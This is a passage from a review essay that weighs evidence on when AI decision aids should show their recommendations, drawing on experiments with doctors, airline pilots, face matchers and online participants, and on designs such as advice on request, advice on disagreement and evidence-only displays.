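Late advice only postpones the evidence, though, and an ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion in either order. In the earlier example of a person and an AI whose errors are independent, the AI is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements, whether the person hears its answer first or last.

The argument for early advice therefore needs further support. People may underweight whatever comes late, which is egocentric discounting, or an early answer may help them decide where to look. Knowing where to look matters when looking takes time. A doctor who already suspects sepsis, for example, can order the right test an hour sooner. But advocates of late advice fear that an early answer also narrows what people look at.

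Process-oriented support partly solves the problem of people discounting late advice, because it gives hints early even though its recommendation comes later. This doesn't help when a system's accuracy comes from combining hundreds of measurements that no person could weigh, because such a system has little to offer besides its conclusion.

### Advice as a challenge to expertise

Experts might also resist late advice because it can feel like being corrected. When an AI's diagnosis appears after the doctor's own, the two are easy to compare, and any contradiction stands out. *The Devil's Advocate* predicts that this will threaten doctors' professional identity, especially for senior experts, whose standing depends on making decisions independently.

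The study tested how the timing of AI input affected 30 experienced physiatrists, doctors who specialise in rehabilitation, as they diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. In a randomised crossover experiment, each doctor worked both with the AI's input available during diagnosis and with it shown only after they had made a diagnosis unaided.

Which arrangement worked better depended on how difficult the case was. In cases of medium difficulty, answering first led doctors to reflect and improved their performance. In difficult cases it could make their performance worse, which the researchers attribute to resistance tied to professional identity. Seeing the AI's input from the start reduced that resistance, but doctors then risked accepting the input automatically in the simpler cases.

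These results are better evidence that timing matters than of why it matters. The abstract breaks the effects down by case difficulty, but it gives no effect sizes and does not compare senior and junior doctors. All 30 doctors were experienced, so such a comparison would have covered only a narrow range of experience. The results for difficult cases also have a simpler explanation. A doctor's first answer is more often wrong in those cases, so reluctance to revise it does more harm, whatever its cause.

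If doctors really resisted the AI's advice more in difficult cases, that supports the identity explanation. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they have good reasons of their own, but doctors should have fewer such reasons in a difficult case. Something else was then probably at work, and hurt pride is a plausible candidate. Researchers could test this by having some doctors keep their first answer to themselves, so that nobody would know the AI had contradicted them.

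Those who favour late advice would say that the purpose of a second opinion is to contradict the first. If early advice persuades experts from the start, it spares them the discomfort of being contradicted, but it also removes disagreements that could have revealed an error.

Disagreement helps only if people can tell often enough who is right, and *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) suggests they may not. In two experiments, 428 and 516 online participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative while seeing an AI's recommendation. Some also saw a second opinion, which they believed came from other people or another AI. Second opinions reduced overreliance on the first AI but increased underreliance, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. The researchers attributed much of the problem to second opinions that contradicted the AI when it was right. The disagreement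 had made people more sceptical of the AI in general, including when they should have followed it.

### What eye doctors said about answering first

In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) asked ophthalmologists at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark what they would think of having to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. The doctors screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Their software looks for small bulges and bleeds in the blood vessels and marks each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds. Patients wait at the hospital for their results, and the doctor must finish each screening within an hour of receiving the images.

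The colours already affected how the doctors worked. When every image was green, they spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. That saves around 100 seconds per patient, at ten images each, although some of the difference may be because healthy eyes are quicker to check. Checking green images quickly is risky because the software looks for only two kinds of damage, and one doctor remembered a large tumour in an image marked green.

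The researchers built a prototype that hid the colours until the doctor had recorded a diagnosis. Doctors who found something abnormal had to explain it in writing before they saw the AI's result. If they found nothing abnormal but the AI did, the prototype showed them what the AI had flagged. Six doctors tried it and talked about it afterwards.

Two of the six doctors disliked losing the colours, since they would have to study every image from scratch. One said that "efficiency is king today", but that this would be the best way to work if she had unlimited time. The other four didn't mind, because they ignored the AI's output or looked at it only after studying the images themselves. All six objected to the extra time needed to justify a diagnosis in writing. Three expected the new procedure to make them more accurate, and the other three thought their diagnoses were already as accurate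 as they could be.

Five of the six said the prototype seemed to be checking their answers, whereas they were used to checking the software's. Three of those five liked the idea. One who did not like it compared it to "the janitor that comes in and lectures the executive".

The same doctor could imagine a skilled AI as a mentor, even though his objection sounds like the threat to identity in the physiatrist study. He complained that this AI wasn't good enough to correct him, and advocates of late advice would accept that as a reason to discount it. He had four years of experience, while the doctor with the most, 16 years, was among those who liked being checked. Six people are too few to settle whether senior experts mind most, but their responses don't support that idea.

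The doctors were also describing a prototype they hadn't used on real patients, and people don't always prefer what helps them most. The sleep scorers in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tended to want AI help from the start, though it improved their accuracy most when they used it as a final check.

All six eye doctors thought that answering first would help less experienced colleagues learn. One also wanted to do it himself occasionally, to make him think and keep him alert through hours of screening. Bach and colleagues similarly recommend switching such measures on periodically, so that doctors get some practice judging alone without feeling that the software is always checking them.

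## The case for changing more than the order: advice on request, on disagreement, or not at all

Bach and colleagues' idea of making doctors answer first only from time to time would vary the timing of advice from case to case, whereas advocates of early and late advice both assume it should stay the same. Some researchers think that early versus late is the wrong thing to argue about. A radiologist, for example, may need no help with nine scans and a great deal with the tenth. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) looked at data from an experiment in which people estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. In 66% of cases, the person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36% it was more accurate, and about a third of those estimates got worse once the person saw the algorithm's figure.

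### Advice on request

The simplest alternative is a button that calls up the recommendation. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this and two related designs in three preregistered experiments. Online participants in Germany, who were not recruited for expertise, judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model had judged every pair and was right 92.5% of the time. Participants knew the model could be wrong, but not how often.

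In Experiment 1a, participants could press a key to see the AI's answer. In Experiment 1b, they always saw the answer, and the key revealed a similarity score, the model's percentage rating of how alike the two faces were. In Experiment 2, they answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Everyone also judged some pairs of faces with all the AI's output shown from the start.

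The table compares each design with that early display. An odds ratio above 1 means better odds of a right answer than with early display, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The last column and the overall figure for Experiment 2 come from combining ratios in the paper.

| Experiment | People | Design | All pairs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 80 | Advice on request | 0.93 | 0.87* | 1.40 |
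| 1a | | – pairs where they asked | | 1.50* | 0.74 |
| 1a | | – pairs where they didn't | | 0.72* | 1.95* |
| 1b | 77 | Score on request: pairs where they asked | 0.73* | 0.70* | 0.92 |
| 1b | | – pairs where they didn't | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 86 | Advice on disagreement | 1.17 | 1.48* | 0.53* |

None of the three designs changed overall accuracy significantly. In Experiment 1a, participants asked for advice on 26.5% of the pairs, and they followed it more often than advice that appeared unasked. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its corrections, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People presumably asked when they were unsure, and someone who is unsure has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. A request button therefore protects people least from wrong advice when they use it.

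Participants seem to have requested the similarity score out of suspicion instead. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs, and more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). Their suspicion was therefore better than chance, but because the AI was so accurate, about seven in eight requests still concerned a right answer. After asking, they agreed with the AI less, which mostly meant rejecting right answers.

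How often people ask for advice depends on the work. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists were given 15 mammograms to rate on the standard five-point scale for breast findings. The AI's rating stayed hidden until they clicked on it. They opened it in 84% of examinations, mostly in the second half of the time they spent on the images. In 52% of examinations they opened a heatmap of suspicious areas and then the rating, and in 9% they opened them in the reverse order. Most of these radiologists chose something close to process-oriented support, with hints first and the recommendation late.

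Looking at the images first did not obviously protect the radiologists. The researchers had deliberately made 27% of the AI's ratings wrong, and the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's rating was right but only 28% when it was wrong. The study had no comparison group working without the AI, so some of those errors might have happened anyway. Still, looking at the images for half a minute before clicking is a much weaker commitment than recording an answer.

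### Advice only on disagreement

In the conditional design of Experiment 2, participants could change or keep their answer after seeing that the AI disagreed. The rates that Kokje and colleagues report give the following outcomes per 1,000 pairs of faces.

| First answer | Message? | Pairs | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | No | 827 | 827 |
| Person and AI both wrong | No | 19 | 0 |
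| Only the AI right | Yes | 98 | 58 |
| Only the person right | Yes | 56 | 47 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 932 |

Accuracy rose from 88.3% for the first answers to 93.2% for the final ones, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 43.6% of disagreements, and did so more often when the AI was right (59%) than when it was wrong (16%). Those who rightly kept their first answer were more confident than those who ended up with a wrong answer, but those who rightly switched were not.

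Kokje and colleagues conclude that people follow advice less when it arrives after a first answer that it contradicts. That is true of the advice people saw, but the rate for early display is inflated by easy pairs on which person and AI would have agreed anyway. When the count for the conditional design also includes the pairs that brought no message, the result reverses, and final answers matched the AI's on about 91% of pairs, against 89% with early display. Participants in the conditional design rejected fewer of the AI's right answers (40 per 1,000 pairs, against 56) and shared more of its wrong ones (28, against 21). The paper's summary, that delaying advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, fits Experiment 1a better than Experiment 2. The figures for wrong answers are uncertain, because each person saw only three of the AI's errors per condition.

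One objection to this design is that participants knew the rule and could take an empty screen as the AI's agreement. In this experiment, 98% of the answers that brought no message were right, but a quarter of the AI's errors matched the person's own and so brought no message either. Showing the AI's answer early would hardly have helped in those cases, because the person would have seen the AI confirm the mistake. The greater danger is that people come to rely on the absence of a message and look less carefully the first time. Kokje and colleagues asked about confidence only after the AI contradicted a participant, so their data can't show whether this happened. A hospital could guard against it by sending another reader a random sample of the cases where the person and the AI agreed.

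### A model that learns when to advise

Noti and Chen's system also starts from the person's own answer, but it shows advice only when it predicts that the advice is more accurate, not whenever the two disagree. A participant reads about a defendant and estimates, in steps of ten percentage points, the risk that the defendant will break the release terms. A risk algorithm makes its own estimate. A second model then uses the case and both estimates to predict whether the algorithm's is more accurate. If so, the participant sees it and can revise their own. Noti and Chen trained this second model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment, for defendants whose later behaviour was known.

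They tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect score is 1.

| When participants saw the algorithm's figure | Score | Adopted it exactly when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
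| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice did slightly better than the ordinary two-step procedure but worse than the algorithm. On a score that uses the plain error instead of its square, the gap between selective and constant advice was wider (0.622 against 0.578), and participants with selective advice beat the algorithm. Advice that appeared only when it was more accurate did better still, but nobody could build such a system because it would require knowing in advance what each defendant would do.

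Participants who saw advice less often took it more seriously, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. It also appeared among those who received advice at random, so it can't be explained only by the model picking cases where people were badly wrong. But random advice led to a lower score than constant advice, so rarity alone doesn't improve decisions. Constant advice also made participants imitate the algorithm in their own first estimates. The algorithm never gave anyone a risk of zero, and people who always saw its figures almost stopped giving zeros, although their zeros had been unusually accurate. People with selective advice kept giving them.

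It is less clear whether the outcome was better for a court. With selective advice, participants wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they also wrongly classed 51% of those who broke their terms as low-risk, up from 42%. The participants were not judges. The method also needs many past cases with known outcomes and a record of how people judged them, which an airline would struggle to collect for diversions.

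Selective advice also suits some people better than others. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) argues that a system should account for how each user responds, because reconciling contradictory advice takes effort, which users waste if they are going to reject the advice anyway. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that people who consider themselves experts stay more willing to use an AI that sometimes gives no advice, while others gradually engage with it less. A policy tuned to the average user could therefore put off the people who need the advice most.

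### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical proposal is to drop the recommendation, an approach Miller called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person names a possible answer, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The person can then try another answer and compare the two. This way, there is no AI recommendation to anchor on or check.

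Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system for guessing whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It gives each feature of the house a weight for each price level:

weight of evidence = log [(how common the feature is at this price) / (how common it is at other prices)]

If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20% of the others do, a fireplace has a weight of log 3 in favour of a high price. A feature that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one that is rarer in expensive houses counts against a high price.

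In the main experiment, 302 lay participants judged 12 houses, each with three possible prices. The model was wrong on half of them by design. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it, and another saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. When the model was wrong, the second group gave its answer 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the group that saw the prediction. When the model was right, the second group gave a different answer more often (24% against 18%). Their probability estimates were somewhat more accurate, and they took no longer. A third group saw the evidence for the model's prediction without learning which price it referred to. When the model was right, they gave a different answer 41% of the time, so hiding the recommendation helped only if people could still compare the options.

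These results depend on an AI that was wrong half the time. If the same rates held for an AI of any accuracy, showing evidence alone would produce more right answers only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. Above that, people would miss more right answers than they would avoid errors. Evidence can also mislead people, as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant who saw it chose that price, but the house had sold for a high one.

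Professionals don't always welcome the extra freedom. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a clinician shown a risk level asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" But clinicians in the same study also worried about legal trouble if they overrode a recommendation that stayed in the patient's record. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that 23 participants who saw only treatments to avoid would have preferred to be shown what to do, while five who saw several options complained of confusion or discomfort when the options diverged. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some work, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

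### Two answers and a rule

All these designs leave one person to weigh the AI's output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose removing that task with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides. For yes-or-no questions, this amounts to a majority vote in which the third voter is needed only to break a tie.

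In the earlier example, the person is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 85%. If a second person as good as the first settled their disagreements, that person would get 80% of them right. Total accuracy would then be about 91%, compared with 88.3% when the first person settled them alone and got 70% right.

Berger and colleagues tested the rule on ten earlier datasets of more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy images, deepfakes and rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case unaided, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

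The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received advice then adopted it only 34% of the time, while the second person independently gave the AI's answer 71% of the time. The rule did worse than advice when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People with advice kept their right answer in 80% of those cases, but the second person rejected the AI's error in only 47%. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right just 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

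The comparison is slightly uneven because the rule involved a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the people receiving advice had no such help. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra person and not from keeping the judgements apart. The second person in these data also didn't know that the case was disputed, whereas a senior doctor called in to settle it would know. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra work but point out that a hospital could reserve its best readers for the disputed cases. Low performers gained most from the rule, scoring 8 points higher than with advice, while high performers scored 1.9 points higher.

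A more basic objection is that the rule takes away the first person's final say. Berger and colleagues answer that a person still endorses every decision, because the AI's answer never stands unless someone has independently reached it. The project page *AI advice or independent aggregation?* adds that advice makes it hard to tell whether an error was the person's or the machine's, whereas separate records show who made it. This reply works well for screening, where two people can read the same image. It works less well for a captain, who is responsible for the flight and can't hand the choice of airport to a colleague on the ground. With five airports to choose from, the colleague might also pick one that neither the captain nor the AI chose. A doctor outvoted by the AI and an absent colleague would probably want to hear their reasons and be able to object before carrying out the treatment,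 which would bring back late advice.

### How shared information limits the gain

Any way of combining a person with an AI, by advice or by rule, depends on how much each knows that the other doesn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat the relevant information as a large pool of cues, of which the person has some and the AI has some. They define

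overlap = (cues that both have) / (all the cues the AI has)

An overlap of 0 means that everything the AI contributes is new to the person, while an overlap of 1 means that the person already knows all of it, however accurate the AI is.

One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%, which may be enough to start treatment. Suppose instead that the AI flagged the patient because of the same blood test that led the doctor to do so, and used no other information. The chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

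A person who knew exactly what they shared with the AI could ignore the repeated part, and advice would never make their decisions worse on average. For someone who neglects the correlation, the model gives a sharp limit. If the overlap is below one half, advice always helps on average. Above that, it helps only if

AI's precision > (prior precision + person's precision) × (2 × overlap − 1)

where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors, and prior precision stands for what anyone would know before looking at the case. If both of those are 1 and the overlap is 0.6, an AI with a precision below 0.4 makes the person's decisions worse. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person with advice does better than either alone. Above 1.2, the AI does better without the person. At an overlap of 0.75 or more there is no level of AI precision at which the pair does best.

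The model assumes that people give repeated evidence too much weight. The students in Yaniv's experiments gave advice too little weight, and someone who makes both errors may end up closer to the right weight than the model predicts. A fixed rule avoids this double-counting, but it can't add information that neither the person nor the AI has. In Kokje and colleagues' Experiment 2, people's first answers were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right and on 25.6% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the two figures would have been about equal. This tendency to err on the same cases as the AI also explains why Berger and colleagues' second readers so often confirmed the AI's mistakes, and it means the 91% in the example above is optimistic.

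Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. They expect overlap to stay roughly stable as AI improves, unless the AI gains new sources of information or people change what they look at. Early advice could change what people look at. A doctor who starts from the AI's diagnosis may examine mainly the features behind it, and so have less of their own to add.

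## Does an early recommendation disrupt the decision maker's work or save time?

The experiment with 32 airline pilots tested whether starting from the machine's answer changed their decisions and how long they took. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots who saw only recommendations to decide quickly but overrely on them, and pilots who saw only hints to overrely less but take longer. They hoped a tool with both would be fast and safe. Overreliance roughly matched their expectations, but decision times did not.

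### Four tools and three emergencies

Each pilot sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the diversion tool on a tablet beside it. The pilots worked for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. All but two were first officers. Every version of the tool had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runway, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each version.

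| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Plain table, nearest airport first |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Ranked table with up to three airports marked |
| Hints | Table with possible problems in yellow or red | The same table, with colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Hints, then recommendations | Table with possible problems in yellow or red | Ranked table with up to three airports marked |

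The "AI" was a hand-tuned formula that scored each airport on many criteria. It subtracted more for failing a criterion than it added for comfortably meeting one. With so many criteria, a pilot could hardly tell why one airport ranked first, much as with a neural network.

All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. The tool favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers had made this case easy so that pilots would begin by trusting the tool.

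In the second emergency, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the tool favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected disagreement because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to fly to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI, because it was about ten minutes closer. The two emergencies therefore provide little evidence about whether the AI changed anyone's choice, but they do show how long pilots took.

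### The Hanover trap

In the third emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The tool ranked Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg and has good ground connections to it, but the tool ignored traffic, and other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too. A pilot had told the researchers about a real closure in which Hanover filled up.

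The researchers made Hanover more tempting by adding slightly poor but workable weather at Berlin, Leipzig and Dresden. They had also warned the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. Any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room, so the pilots who chose Hanover had not thought of traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Relative risk compared with no AI (95% interval) | One-sided p | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
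|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – | – | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 0.02 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 0.14 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 0.28 | 5 of 8 |

Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group without AI (p = 0.02). Its pilots were six times as likely to choose Hanover, but the confidence interval runs from slightly less likely to 39 times as likely. The interval includes no difference, despite the significant test, because it relies on an approximation that works poorly with eight people per group. The test was one-sided, so it counted only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.04, and neither p-value would be significant after a strict correction for three comparisons.

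Seven of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover, but only five did so because of traffic (last column of the table). The other two never mentioned traffic and preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer. If we count only pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic, the group with hints and then recommendations did as well as the group without AI.

The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both set the tool's suggestions aside and worked out their own options. That fits the argument that people notice more when they reason forward from the facts. But they chose to ignore the tool, and pilots who do that may be more thorough anyway.

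Comparing the two groups that saw recommendations is more useful for the question of timing, because one of them had also had hints during normal flight. Six of eight pilots chose Hanover in one group and three of eight in the other. The same one-sided test gives a p of about 0.16 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a recommendation can lead pilots into a trap than that earlier hints protect them.

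The hints also caused trouble. Half of the pilots who saw only hints chose Hanover, although nothing recommended it. The red mark on Berlin's wet runway seems to have put some of them off. Pilots without the colours briefly dismissed the wet runway as a concern or didn't mention it. The airline's wishes may also have influenced the choice, since pilots who asked heard that it would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

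### Where the time went

Zhang and colleagues timed each decision from when the pilot opened the tool, or switched it to emergency mode, until the pilot named an airport. After the engine failure, all three groups with AI decided faster than the group without it. Recommendations alone saved 85 seconds (p = 0.066), hints saved 99 seconds (p = 0.025) and the combination saved 119 seconds (p = 0.006). The three AI groups did not differ significantly from one another. Recommendations seemed to save time compared with a plain table, but no more than a table with coloured warnings did.

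In the medical emergency, pilots without AI were about as fast as those with only recommendations or only hints. Most pilots looked first at the nearest airport, which takes little time without help. Pilots with both recommendations and hints were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.073), and the 95% interval runs from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. When Hamburg closed, nobody was in a hurry, and the four groups took about equally long.

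A recommendation is quick to use if it confirms a plan the pilot already has. A pilot who has been watching Casablanca during the flight knows its weather and runway before the passenger falls ill, and has little left to check when the tool puts Casablanca first. A pilot who first sees the name in the recommendation has to check all of this after the emergency has begun, and also make sure that no other airport is better. Six of the eight pilots with the combination used the recommendation as confirmation, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations.

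Preparation mostly moves this work to before the timing begins. The published times don't include whatever the pilots did with the tool in normal flight. Leaving out that time is reasonable for a crew with hours of cruising ahead, but less so for an emergency doctor.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI's hints. The groups without hints couldn't open the table until the emergency began, so the groups with hints also had more time to look at the data. Thirty of the 32 pilots said seeing so much information at a glance helped most, and even the version without AI offered that. A fifth group with the plain table throughout the flight would have separated the effect of the hints from that of the extra time.

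Plans prepared in advance could also stop fitting when the situation changed. Eight of the 16 pilots with hints visibly used a prepared plan when the passenger fell ill, but only two did so in each of the other emergencies. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reorient themselves. Before Hamburg closed, they had been preparing for an urgent landing, but the closure meant they needed a convenient airport near their destination. Once a plan no longer fitted, pilots with the combination tended to start from the tool's list, as the other pilots did.

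None of the four versions withheld the recommendation until the pilot had made a decision. That idea came from the interviews after the experiment, including a captain's comparison with consulting a first officer. Even in the combined version, the recommendation came late only for a pilot who already had a plan. The experiment therefore compares unprepared pilots with better prepared ones more than early advice with late advice.

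The study also didn't test the case that matters most to advocates of early advice, in which the AI is right and most pilots would otherwise be wrong. Pilots without AI mostly made the same choice as the tool in the first two emergencies, and in the third the tool was wrong. The results therefore don't show which version would have made pilots ignore good advice. The pilots also worked alone, whereas an airliner has two, and a second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover.

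### Recommendations that arrive after the choice

The danger in the cockpit was that the recommendation came before pilots had thought enough, but in an emergency department it may come after the doctors have already decided. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an online experiment in which 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians judged whether seriously injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds on each of 12 cases and had until 30 seconds after it ended to answer.

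In three cases the clinicians had no AI. In three others, a display collected the findings as they came up in the report and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a recommendation on each treatment at the end of the report. The researchers had deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

In about half of the decisions, the clinicians gave a first answer before hearing the physical examination findings. The system had a recommendation for 408 decisions, but in 134 of them, about a third, the clinicians had moved on to the next case before it appeared and never saw it.

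Recommendations that did appear on time changed few answers, for better or worse. When clinicians had already given a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched in 15 cases and kept the wrong answer in 51. When they had given a right answer and then saw an incorrect recommendation, they switched in 2 cases and kept the right answer in 29. Such small effects are what one would expect if people discount advice they receive after deciding.

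Even so, the clinicians were more accurate with the display and recommendations than without AI (odds ratio 1.80, 95% interval 1.21 to 2.70), and they took no longer to decide. Accuracy with the display alone didn't differ significantly from accuracy in either of those conditions. The researchers conclude that recommendations can help in an emergency without slowing decisions.

The recommendations probably did not produce most of that gain. Of the final answers given before the end of the report, 64% were right in cases where a recommendation would follow, compared with 55% in cases with the display alone. The two displays were the same until then. The 64% excludes people who later changed a wrong answer, but they were too few to explain much of the gap. Clinicians were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. Chance may explain part of the result, or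 people may think harder when they know a recommendation is coming.

The finding on time is weak evidence too. The length of the spoken report largely determined how long each case took, and no group received a recommendation at the start, so the experiment can't show whether earlier advice would have saved time or changed more minds.

Earlier advice would also have been worse, because the findings were still coming in. A system that recommends a transfusion when the ambulance calls may stop a team from preparing for the wrong treatment, but it has less information than it will five minutes later. A radiologist's software doesn't have this problem because the whole image is available from the start. In an emergency, the best time for a recommendation depends on both when the system has enough information and when the doctor is ready for it.

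Clinicians disagreed about whether it was bad to be interrupted by a contrary recommendation. A surgeon found the interruption "discomfiting", but an emergency doctor found it useful even when the AI was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". Seven physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* also wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of the seven had seen a single recommended treatment.

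That experiment also suggests that people can keep thinking for themselves after seeing a plain recommendation. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions, although always following the recommendation would have achieved only 31.8%. They often moved toward the AI's plan without fully adopting it, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but changing the drugs. Unaided physicians chose one of the best treatments in 47.1% of decisions, which was not significantly different from 56.3%. The researchers did not vary when the advice appeared, so physicians might have done even better if they had answered first.

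### A first answer against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of recommendation timing under time pressure. Online participants prescribed medicine to fictional sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules, such as that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and that low blood pressure together with certain other symptoms calls for tranquillisers. Participants chose one medicine, which could be the best one, an acceptable but inferior one worth half a point, or a wrong one.

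The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its recommendation with the puzzle. Others saw it only after they had answered, and could then change their answer. To create pressure, the researchers showed a clock for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds for revising an answer. Participants could go over the time on the second clock, but its numbers then turned red.

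In the first experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without the clocks. People finished each puzzle about 17 seconds faster with early advice in both conditions. But those who had worked against the clocks kept up much of their pace once the clocks were gone, so the researchers could not cleanly measure how people behaved without pressure. In the second experiment, they assigned each of 316 participants to work either with or without the clocks for the full 20 minutes.

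| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure, no AI | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No pressure, early advice | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| No pressure, late advice | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Pressure, no AI | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Pressure, early advice | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Pressure, late advice | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

Without time pressure, showing the advice early or late made no significant difference to speed, score or overreliance, which here includes accepting an inferior medicine. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice early were 14 seconds faster than those who saw it late and scored about the same, but they accepted more of the AI's mistakes. They were barely faster than people with no AI, so the main benefit of early advice was a better score in about the same time. Late advice brought a similar improvement but took longer, because people had to solve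 the puzzle and then reconsider their answer.

The value of those 14 seconds depends on the job. At these speeds, someone with early advice would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for someone with late advice. The person with early advice would also accept about seven faulty recommendations, compared with about four for the other. A clinic with a long queue might accept more errors in return for speed if mistakes were easy to correct. A crew has only one diversion to decide, so it can't make up for a bad choice by deciding more cases.

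Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who accepted many of the AI's mistakes in the first half of the session tended to do so again in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of people who received a random mix of early, late and no advice under pressure, late advice raised these heavy users' scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others scored about the same with early or late advice and were generally faster with early advice. A system could therefore show its answer late only to people who have accepted many of its mistakes, though nobody has yet tested such a rule on new participants.

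The puzzles suited early advice because participants could check an answer faster than they could find one. The AI explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom, and the rules for checking it were on the screen. A pilot checking an airport has to consider the weather, the fuel and the passengers, and may need to ask about things the tool doesn't know. Early advice saves time when an answer is much easier to check than to find, which may be why it helped more clearly with the puzzles than in the cockpit.

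The two experiments also started timing at different points in the work. Nobody could prepare for the next alien, so participants who had to answer first did all their thinking while being timed. The pilots with hints had done some of their thinking beforehand. Showing a recommendation late slows the decision if the person starts thinking only when the case arrives, but it may add almost no time if they already have a view.

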